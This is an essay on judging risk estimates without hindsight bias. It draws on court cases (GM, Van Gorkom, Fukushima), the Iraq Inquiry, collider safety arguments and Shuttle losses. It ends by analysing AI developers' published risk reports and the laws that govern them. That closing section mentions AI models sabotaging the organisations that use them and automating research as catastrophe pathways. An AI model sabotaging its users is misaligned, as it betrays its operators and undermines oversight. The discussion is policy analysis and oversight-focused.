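In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people badly burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) attributes the jury's award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. To test whether such analysis itself provokes jurors, Viscusi, an economist, gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident and varied whether the company had weighed risk against cost before deciding not to improve the design.

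The mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis, and their awards were larger when it had placed a higher value on human life. This is backwards if punitive damages are meant to make companies careful, because a company that values lives more highly will spend more on safety. One likely reason is that jurors start from whatever large number they see and adjust from there, so a value of $3 million per life gives them a higher starting point than $800,000.

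The jurors may have been less confused than this suggests. Punitive damages are usually for defendants who knowingly disregard a danger, and a company that has estimated the expected deaths can't say it didn't know. A juror may also believe that a firm has no right to trade strangers' lives for its own savings, however large. Such a juror is judging by the record, but under a moral rule that the record's author did not expect. Viscusi holds that businesses should balance risk against cost, as government agencies do when they set safety standards, and on that view the jurors are penalising good practice.

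In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial, and that mock jurors could not or would not follow model instructions designed to produce efficient awards. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared jurors with a sample of state judges. The judges made fewer errors about risk and were less inclined to think that only zero risk is acceptable. A candid estimate is therefore probably safer in front of a judge than a jury.

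Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie used such experiments to argue for taking punitive damages away from juries. Lempert rejects their argument in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. When the US Supreme Court decided in 2008 how much Exxon owed for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research to which Viscusi had contributed, because Exxon had funded some of it. Exxon's funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but independent replications would be more useful than further experiments from the same group.

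### The business judgment rule

American courts treat company directors much more gently than carmakers. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was in the company's interest. A shareholder who sues them must overturn that presumption before the court will examine whether the decision was good. Rothrock (1983), in *Special Litigation Committees and the Judicial Business Judgment Morass*, gives the usual reasons for the rule: it encourages directors to take risks, and without it capable people would refuse to serve and courts could not cope with the lawsuits.

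Judge Ralph Winter gave a reason closer to the argument for written estimates in *Joy v. North* (1982). The case concerned a Connecticut bank's loans to a property company that employed the son of the bank's chief executive. Winter wrote that business decisions are often made quickly and with incomplete information, and that a court cannot easily reconstruct the circumstances years later, when a reasoned decision may look like "a wild hunch". He added that shareholders choose to bear the risk and can spread it by owning shares in many companies. If courts punished directors for failed gambles, directors would become more cautious than their shareholders want.

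The court in *Joy* did not give the directors the protection they hoped for. The bank had appointed a committee of outside directors, who recommended dropping the suit against most of the defendants, but the court refused by two votes to one to defer to them. Winter reasoned that whether to continue a lawsuit is a decision about the present, so there is no danger of deceptive hindsight, and that a judge should look at the committee's data and reasoning as well as its "naked conclusions". Rothrock calls the opinion ill-considered and fears that it forces judges to make business decisions they have no training for. But the data and reasoning Winter demanded are also what a reviewer needs from any risk estimate under the evidence standard.

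The rule can protect directors even after very large losses. After the financial crisis, shareholders sued Citigroup's directors over the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, pointing to warning signs in the market. The Delaware court held that "even catastrophic losses" from business risk are not by themselves evidence of misconduct (quoted in WSGR 2009). The warning signs were not enough to overcome the presumption either.

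*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the major exception, and its shareholders had done rather well. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it to the financier Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the market price was about $38. He called a board meeting for the next day and told almost nobody what it was about. According to the opinion, which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints, the directors listened to him for twenty minutes, had no documents to study and approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening, before he or any other director had read it.

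The directors pointed to the premium of 45% over the market price and to the four months after the meeting, when the company had looked for a higher bid. No better offer survived, and holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale, with 7.25% against. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected this "post hoc approach", considered only the information reasonably available to the directors on the day, and found them grossly negligent. The premium proved little, because the directors themselves thought the share price was too low and nobody had worked out what the company was worth. The directors also claimed to have reserved the right to accept a better offer, but the minutes of the meeting did not mention it.

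The court kept hindsight out of its review, even though hindsight favoured the defendants in this case. If a good result could excuse a careless decision, directors would be judged by results. The court faulted the directors for not informing themselves, and the lack of documents was part of the evidence for that. It did not require extensive paperwork. A one-page valuation with honest reasoning might have helped them more than a long report that nobody read, as the Nimrod safety case illustrates.

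The decision alarmed company boards. Premiums for directors' insurance rose sharply, and Delaware soon let companies adopt charters that exempt directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, which most have done. According to Open Casebook, it is doubtful that a Delaware court would hold directors liable on the same facts today.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The water knocked out the power supply for the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The courts that dealt with the disaster could draw on two unusually definite documents written years before it.

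The first was a July 2002 assessment by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. It covered a rare kind of earthquake that produces a much larger tsunami than the shaking would suggest. Records showed three along the Japan Trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. None of the three was known to have happened off Fukushima. The experts nevertheless thought one could occur anywhere along the trench, and put the chance for any given stretch at about 6% in 30 years, or one every 530 years. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C on a scale from A to D.

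The second document came from TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. In 2008 its engineering subsidiary took a model of the 1896 earthquake, the deadliest of the three, moved it to the trench off Fukushima, and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. The four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO's working estimate had been 5.7 metres. Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, heard the new figure in June. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the method before TEPCO built anything. A paper for an internal meeting that September described tsunami measures as unavoidable, and staff were to collect the copies afterwards. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

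Four rulings followed from these documents:

| Date | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the state compensate residents because it did not order TEPCO to act? | No |
| 13 July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must former executives compensate TEPCO for its losses? | Yes, four of them, with 13.3 trillion yen |
| 5 March 2025 | Supreme Court | Were two former executives criminally negligent? | No |
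| 6 June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the award of July 2022 stand? | No |

These courts addressed different questions. In June 2022 the Supreme Court considered what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the wave implied by the 2002 assessment, without deciding whether the state should have foreseen the tsunami. TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall, mainly against water from the south-east. The real earthquake was far bigger than the one in the assessment, and the sea also came in from the east, so three of the four judges thought the plant would probably have flooded anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the state should also have required TEPCO to make the buildings watertight, which could have prevented the accident.

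The judges in that case used the old documents to establish what a careful regulator would have done, and the actual tsunami to establish whether those steps would have worked. This is a proper use of the outcome, because deciding whether an omission caused a disaster requires knowing what happened.

The criminal case had a stricter standard of proof. Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three executives over the deaths of 44 people, most of them patients evacuated from a nearby hospital, and argued that the executives should have shut the plant down. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. One later died, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. It agreed that the 2002 assessment had not shown them a realistic enough possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres.

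The Tokyo District Court in 2022 and the Tokyo High Court in 2025 disagreed most clearly, because they were deciding the same claim by TEPCO's shareholders. The District Court held that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough that the executives had to act on it. It accepted that Muto could reasonably consult the civil engineers, but found it inexcusable to do nothing in the meantime, when TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight in about two years. The High Court thought the assessment deserved respect but did not give the executives enough reason to see the danger as real and pressing. It treated the precaution at issue as shutting the reactors down until the defences were ready, a step that needed stronger grounds. The shareholders said they would appeal.

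Hand's formula helps to explain how two courts could read the same documents so differently. With one such earthquake every 530 years and a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss, *P* × *L*, is about 25 billion yen a year. Watertight doors would have been worth buying to avoid a loss of that size. Shutting down the whole plant would have meant replacing its output with oil and gas, which would have cost much more than that every year, so it would not have been worthwhile unless the risk was far higher. (This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses a loss figure from after the accident and assumes that every such earthquake would have caused that loss.) A court's view of the evidence therefore depends partly on which precaution it thinks the defendants should have taken.

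None of the courts treated the meltdown as proof of negligence, and to that extent they judged by the record. But the record did not settle the case, because the shareholders could cite the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, while the executives could cite the C grades and the lack of any earlier earthquake of this kind off Fukushima. TEPCO's papers contained no careful explanation from 2008 of why the company thought it safe to wait for the civil engineers and what would make it stop waiting. The executives had to supply much of that reasoning later, when they testified in their own defence.

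### The Iraq Inquiry

Public inquiries also have to answer the complaint that everything looks obvious afterwards. The British inquiry into the Iraq war, under Sir John Chilcot, published its report in July 2016. Tony Blair, who as prime minister had joined the American invasion in March 2003, told the inquiry that nobody could have known in advance about the difficulties that followed. Chilcot replied, "We do not agree that hindsight is required." The inquiry had found explicit pre-invasion warnings of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaida activity in Iraq.

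Some of these warnings had reached Blair from his intelligence advisers, who told ministers in February 2003 that an invasion would increase the threat from al-Qaida. Others came from Blair himself, who told President Bush in a note that January that fighting between Iraq's rival groups was "the biggest risk" they faced once the regime began to collapse.

An inquiry that reads enough files can always find warnings that came true. British officials had also put real effort into preparing for burning oil wells, chemical attacks and a humanitarian disaster with huge numbers of refugees, and most of that did not happen on the scale they feared. Someone who collects only the correct warnings will think the aftermath was more predictable than it was.

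Blair's note is harder to dismiss as one warning among many, because he had ranked the risk himself. To criticise the planning, the inquiry only had to show that ministers had recognised civil conflict as a serious danger and had not made sure that anyone had an adequate plan for it, not that it was likely. Because of the documents, ministers could not have pleaded ignorance under the belief standard, even if Iraq had stayed peaceful.

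### The incentive to leave no record

These cases conflict on whether it is safer to write a risk down. Trans Union's directors would have been better off with a valuation, but Blair would have had an easier time without his note. Citigroup's directors kept their protection despite losing their shareholders a fortune, while General Motors faced a record award partly because it had done the calculations.

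A written record is most likely to protect its author when the people who bear the risk agreed to bear it, as shareholders do, and when a judge reviews the decision under a rule that protects honest mistakes. It also helps if the author considered the alternatives and acted on the conclusion. A record is most likely to count against its author when the author weighed strangers' lives against the company's money, when a jury reads it, or when the author identified a danger and then did nothing. Blame for ignoring a known danger is often fair. If TEPCO's executives had believed the 2008 estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami and ignored it to save money, it should have counted against them.

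A company has to decide whether to write a risk analysis before it knows how a court will treat it. Suppose a manufacturer sees a 2% chance of a serious accident with a new product, and expects a jury to award £30 million more after an accident if the jury sees a written analysis comparing costs and deaths. Writing the analysis has an expected cost of 0.02 × £30 million = £600,000. If the analysis also has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a change that would save the company £5 million, its expected benefit is £500,000. The company is financially better off not writing it, even if the change would also have saved lives.

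A company can try to escape this by discussing the risk only orally, or by routing the discussion through its lawyers so that opponents can't demand to see it. Both make it harder for the company's own engineers to find mistakes. It can also document its procedures at length but leave out the odds, which satisfies a court that asks whether the board deliberated but gives a later reviewer little information about the risk. Staying silent also carries legal risk, because a court that applies the evidence standard can hold people responsible for what they should have found out. Kamin and Rachlinski expect a different distortion, that potential defendants will overspend on precautions because they know a jury will judge them in hindsight.

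Requiring every company to write a risk analysis would remove some of the disadvantage of being the only one to do so. But Ford wrote its famous calculation for a regulator, and people still treated it as an admission of guilt. Legislators could keep such analyses out of court, but then companies could not use them to show they had been careful, and some could hide what they knew about a risk. Delaware responded to the problem by letting companies exempt their directors from damages for careless decisions. This reduces a director's personal risk in writing down doubts, but also in approving a merger without reading the agreement.

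## What an outcome can still reveal about an estimate

Premise 6 is that once reviewers have the record, they learn little more from the outcome about whether somebody decided well. Courts sometimes need the outcome for another purpose, as when the Japanese judges asked whether a sea wall would have stopped the real tsunami.

### When the reviewer knows less than the decision-maker

Hershey and Baron (1992) write that if the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge, the outcome can be "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality". In *Finding Error* (2003), the law professor Sanchirico quotes this sentence and adds that the decision-maker must also be unable or unwilling to reveal everything he knew. Both conditions are common in court. Yet when Sanchirico searched the large legal literature on hindsight bias, he found only two mentions of this rational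 use of outcomes, both in footnotes.

Raanan Lipshitz, in a 1995 reply to Hershey and Baron, objected that their argument rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must have come from a bad decision. The objection would be fair against anyone who treated the result as proof, but a result can make it more probable that the decision was bad without proving it. *Hindsight Evidence*, by Maggie Wittlin, shows how to calculate the increase. The reviewer divides the probability of the outcome if the decision was bad by its probability if the decision was good, then multiplies the earlier odds of a bad decision by this *likelihood ratio* to get the new odds.

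Suppose a reviewer reads Ford's file, which puts the risk of the operation at 8%, but suspects that the surgeon knew of something that raised it to 60% and left it out. Ford's death is 7.5 times as likely if the suspicion is right (60 ÷ 8). How much this matters depends on how complete the file is:

| Chance of a hidden warning, before the result | If Ford dies | If Ford survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (a thin file) | 45% | 5% |
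| 1 in 1,000 (every letter and test result is there) | 0.7% | 0.04% |

Ford's death is a good reason to question the surgeon if we have only the thin file, but it changes almost nothing if we have the full one. Premise 6 therefore holds for this kind of inference if the record is complete.

In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), which Wittlin discusses, a police officer shot a driver who reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that this fact was irrelevant, because the jury should not know more than the officer knew when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. They had the better argument, because although the officer could not have known that the driver was unarmed, a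 man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one. The jury could use the fact to work out what the officer saw, and then judge him only on that.

Even someone who writes an honest estimate leaves things out. Hedden points out in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that an experienced railway worker has seen much that no briefing paper could convey. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about an experiment in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed rail down. If the patient fell out, perhaps he was less alert than the description suggested, and the colleague could have seen that.

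In ordinary life, it is hard to say how much of an outcome's influence is bias, because the outcome can be evidence of how sound the decision was. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the 2012 Games and about the decision, seven years earlier, to hold them in London. Those who thought the Games had gone well tended to think better of the decision (the correlation was 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). But the committee that chose London had an inspection team's report on the competing cities, which the respondents presumably had not read. If the Games went well, that is some evidence that the committee had good grounds. Blank and colleagues call the influence of an outcome a bias only to the degree that people give it undue weight.

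### What the evidence supported

Hedden argues that the outcome can be informative even to a reviewer who has all the decision-maker's evidence, because people can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. In his example, someone has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the calculation. One version puts an exposed person's chance of getting the cancer at 99.9%, and the other puts it at 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version was probably right, although the data have not changed.

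Bronfman defends the same conclusion in *Rationality in Hindsight* by comparing rationality to an expert. If an excellent lawyer had read the same statutes as you and was confident that a regulation was legal, you would be more confident too. You should defer at least as much to what ideal reasoning from the statutes would conclude. The hypothesis that it was rational to expect an outcome therefore predicts that outcome, and it loses some support if the outcome doesn't occur. Bronfman accepts that this looks unfair to people who could not have known the outcome. His answer is in effect the one that applies to the unarmed driver. We still judge the reasoning, and we use the result as evidence of how good it was.

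The argument seems right, but the effect is often small. Nora, who didn't hire a marquee for her concert, put the chance of heavy rain at 15%. Suppose her committee thinks it equally likely that the weather records really supported 25%, just above the point where she should have hired one. After a downpour, the committee should raise the probability that 25% was right from 50% to 62.5%. After a dry evening, the committee should lower it to about 47%, so neither result would justify a confident verdict on her estimate.

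Hedden concludes that attempts to correct hindsight bias, such as hiding the outcome from jurors, may be a step in the wrong direction. That follows only if people adjust their judgments by roughly the right amount when they learn the outcome, and he concedes that they can adjust too much. His argument also does not apply to the roulette experiment, in which raters marked a gambler down for losing, because nothing about the wheel was hidden and nobody was unsure what an 80% chance of winning supported.

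### The chance that the argument is wrong

For a very small stated risk, doubts about the reasoning matter much more. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

**Total risk = (chance the argument is sound × stated risk) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)**

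Take a report that puts the risk at one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of disaster if it does. Then the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second part. Making the stated risk smaller would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford about the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the report in the example had said 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be one in 10,000.

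The same numbers show what a reviewer can learn from the result:

| | Chance that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 1% |
| After a disaster | 99% |
| After a safe result | 0.99% |

A disaster is almost certainly due to the flaw, because otherwise a one-in-a-million event took place. A safe result would have been very likely with or without the flaw, so it is almost no evidence for the report. Premise 6 therefore fails badly for reports of tiny risks, but only after a disaster. Even then, a reviewer applying the evidence standard has to find the flaw and ask whether the authors could have noticed it.

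Ord and colleagues give an example from Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced LA-602. In 1954 its designers expected a bomb called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The designers understood the theory, but they had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model of the explosion. The yield showed at once that something was wrong with the estimate, but not how hard the mistake would have been to catch beforehand.

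Error rates in other fields help judge whether 1% is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw. Journals formally retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose 1 or 2% of the time. A safety report also contains many steps, and Ord and colleagues count about 30 in the supernova argument by Dar and colleagues. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the argument's bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

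The last number in the formula, the risk if the argument is flawed, is the hardest to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider, and that it would be overly bold to set it very low without an argument. Busza and colleagues had in effect offered such an argument for the Brookhaven collider when they replied that far-fetched assumptions do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Similarly, a bridge is probably still safe if the proof of its safety contains an algebra mistake. Someone who puts the risk if the argument is flawed at one in a million, instead of 1%, gets a total of one in a million, so the formula does not change the estimate. The formula is most useful for making people state and defend this number.

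Authors can also reduce the chance of a flaw by giving several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did for black holes in 2008. They argued that black holes would evaporate, that those that didn't would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and that any which neither evaporated nor kept their charge would already have destroyed stars we can still see.

We learn even less from a quiet result when the disaster would have killed the reviewers. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroy planets, every observer would be on a planet that had survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with data on when planets form and arrived at a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion still held. By then the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years on the strength of a report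 that contained this gap, and its safe operation had given nobody a reason to look for it.

### Many estimates and two lost Shuttles

A single result is weak evidence about most estimates, but a long series can be strong evidence. If an estimator gives each of 100 independent events a 10% chance, 4 to 16 occurrences would be consistent with good calibration, but 30 would show that her estimates were far too low. Testing very small estimates takes a much longer series. If she gives each of 100 events a 1 in 100,000 chance and the true chance is ten times higher, there is still a 99% chance that none happens and the error goes undetected.

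Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that each estimate is well founded. A surgeon who quotes every patient an 8% risk of death will be well calibrated if 8% of them die, but he will still have misled Grant, whose own risk was 60%.

The Space Shuttle provides an unusually clear test, because NASA's managers and engineers had given very different risk estimates before the first loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) remarks that there were no large statistical trials in the *Challenger* case, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough and contested estimates from experts. By the time the programme ended in 2011, the Shuttle's record amounted to at least a modest trial, with 135 flights and the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

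If the risk on each flight is *p*, and the flights are independent, the chance of two or more losses is one minus the chance of none or exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴

| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |

Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Someone who had been 99% sure that the managers were right and the engineers wrong would have to become almost certain of the opposite. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last one were only 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers'.

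The test assumes that the risk stayed the same for 30 years, but NASA reduced it by changing the boosters after 1986 and making many other improvements. No plausible pattern of changes would make a figure of 1 in 100,000 credible. But the losses don't show that the engineers were right, either. If the risk on the early flights was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, as NASA later estimated, the chance of exactly one loss in the first 25 was 19%. If it was a constant 1 in 100, the chance was 20%. The *Challenger* accident alone therefore couldn't show whether the engineers' estimate was sound or ten times too low.

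### Missing records

These tests are fair only if the reviewer sees all the estimates, or a sample that does not depend on how things turned out. Suppose an agency approves 100 projects, each with a written 10% risk of failure, and ten fail, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated. Inquiries publish the files of all ten failures, but only ten of the 90 successful projects' files survive a clear-out of the archive. A historian will find 20 estimates of 10% and ten failures, and conclude that the real risk was 50%. If the agency instead publishes its 90 successes and admits to one failure, the failure rate will be 1.1% and the agency will seem to have greatly overestimated its risks.

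The cases so far show both kinds of distortion. Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so most of the records that become public are about disasters. The other kind appeared when TEPCO planned to collect the copies of its 2008 paper on tsunami measures after the meeting, and when NASA's leaders disbanded the team that had produced a gloomy estimate for Apollo. The people who hold the records often know the outcome when they decide what to keep.

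Choosing which cases to study can have the same effect as losing files. Among 100 independent projects that each have a true 1% risk of failure, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. A critic who picks out that project and says that a 1% event is too unlikely to be bad luck is ignoring the other 99. The Shuttle is also famous because it failed, but the discrepancy between its estimated risk and its record is too large for selection to explain. Even if a thousand programmes of 135 flights had each had a true risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance that any of them would suffer two losses is only about 1 in 1,000.

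The remedy is to finalize the list of estimates before anyone knows the results, and to give a copy to somebody with no stake in them. Missing entries can then be counted as missing instead of being left out of the total unnoticed. For disasters that nobody could observe repeatedly, Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same method also predicts smaller, more common accidents. A model of a chemical plant that puts the risk of a major explosion at one in a million a year should also predict how often valves will leak, and the plant's staff can count the leaks.

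### Evidence and blame

So far this section has treated the outcome only as evidence of how good an estimate or a decision was. Many people think the outcome also matters in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines *moral luck* as a case in which we correctly judge someone even though much of what we judge them for depends on factors beyond their control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, said he had expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms.

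Two careful people both forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only the second driver hits and kills a child. If a perfect record shows that they took exactly the same risk for the same reasons, the result is no longer evidence about their conduct, but most of us would still blame the second driver more. Hartman defends the view in *In Defense of Moral Luck* that a bad result can itself make someone more blameworthy. If that is right, the record can't make the child's death irrelevant to blame.

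Williams's fictional Gauguin raises a harder problem, because Williams thought that only success could justify Gauguin's choice. An honest written estimate ("perhaps one chance in ten") would show how Gauguin saw the gamble, but on Williams's view, whether he was justified would still depend on the paintings.

Adam Smith thought we should judge people only by what they intended, and some recent philosophers agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this does not remove luck. Nagel distinguished luck in results from luck in our circumstances, our character and the earlier causes of our actions, and the last three also affect what we intend. Hartman gives the example of two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe. Only one happens to be offered a bribe, so only one forms the intention to take it. If luck always cancelled blame, we would have to treat the two judges alike,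 and eventually we could not blame anybody for anything.

That is a serious problem for a general theory of blame, but a less serious one for reviewing a decision. A reviewer can take people's circumstances and character as given and ask how well they chose with the information they had. The result comes after the choice, so the reviewer can leave it out without also removing every other kind of luck.

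It may be sensible to punish bad results more severely while admitting that the decision was no worse. Baron and Hershey suggest two reasons. What someone knew is usually hard to find out, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when we do know, keeping to the general rule may set a clearer precedent. The driver who killed the child also owes the parents an apology and perhaps compensation, which the other driver does not. But an employer who was hiring one of them to drive a bus, and knew everything about how each had looked after his car, would have no reason to prefer the lucky one.

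## Risk assessments published by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish assessments of how dangerous those models are. Nobody knows yet how most of these gambles will end, so readers can test the assessments against the six premises before a catastrophe, or a long period without one, influences their judgment.

### What the developers write down

The most common record is the system card, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish with each major model. Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. These cards describe tests of, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Each company also has a policy that sets danger thresholds in advance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for an internal advisory group, while outsiders mostly see the system card. Since late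 2025, Google DeepMind has published separate reports that apply its Frontier Safety Framework to particular models.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader, because they cover all of the company's models and safeguards together. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. It considers four ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe:

- AI models sabotage the organisations that use them.
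- AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power.
- Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- Better-resourced teams use AI to develop new ones.

For each risk, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and what stands in the way, and then gives a rating such as "very low". Unlike the collider physicists, it also says why it thinks the risk is worth taking. The company argues that continuing to develop AI keeps it in a position to do various beneficial things. This is a real argument about benefits, but almost any developer could make it about itself.

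Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a *coverage date*, up to 30 days before publication, and does not have to be complete about later developments. Anthropic may remove sensitive passages from the public version, but it must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

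External review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outsider couldn't judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, as long as they leave out confidential details.

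Each report must also identify where the safeguards differed from their description in the previous report. Without such a rule, a company has little reason to revisit a reassuring report that nobody is complaining about.

### What the law makes them keep

California's law on frontier AI, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that redacts anything must keep the redacted text for five years. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

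SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception combines the belief and evidence standards, so it doesn't cover an honest but careless statement or a defensible one that the developer didn't believe. A later accident would not by itself make a statement unlawful.

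New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Amendments then replaced much of the bill with language modelled on California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, normally by the time the model goes on the market, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The public gets a summary at most. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The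 requirement to state those conditions matters most to a later reviewer, because none of the collider reports fully met it.

None of these rules requires a developer to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether California's five-year rule covers the full text of Anthropic's Risk Reports, because Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its own policy.

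### Which came first, the assessment or the release?

The table compares release dates with publication dates. For the Claude models, Anthropic lists the releases and system cards on its Transparency Hub.

| Model | Release | Assessment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card | 23 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Model card | 22 days later |
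| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | System card | Same day |
| | | Pilot sabotage report | Five months later |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | System card | Same day |
| | | Sabotage report | Five days later |
| | | First Risk Report | Later in February |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | System card | June 2026 |
| | | Second Risk Report | 14 August 2026 |

A system card published on release day must have existed beforehand, at least as a draft. Most of the longer assessments came later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment as practice for future obligations. It relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August, three months after Opus 4 went on sale (Anthropic, 2025). Like LA-602, the report came too late to show that anyone had done the analysis when the company decided to release the model.

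The delay had shrunk to five days for Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which the model's system card had promised "shortly after the launch". Anthropic had committed to writing such reports because it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It preferred to make the safety argument anyway rather than rely on a subjective judgement that the argument was unnecessary.

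For sabotage, though, the date to check is the start of internal use, not public release, because the main worry is a model that interferes with work inside an AI company. Anthropic notes that it used Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, internally before customers got it, so a report on release day comes after the riskier decision. Anthropic has since begun reviewing models before it uses them widely itself. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, this early review is much shorter and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible.

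Coverage dates create another gap. The second Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July 2026, so it omits Claude Opus 5, which came out later that month. Customers were already using the model when the report was published.

### Two versions of one review

In a May 2026 review, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 or any weaker model was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not give enough evidence to establish this.

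METR thought the survey showed little because it was small and poorly framed, and its answer options were too coarse. METR had also found in its own research that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and had focused on full automation, overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research dangerously before then.

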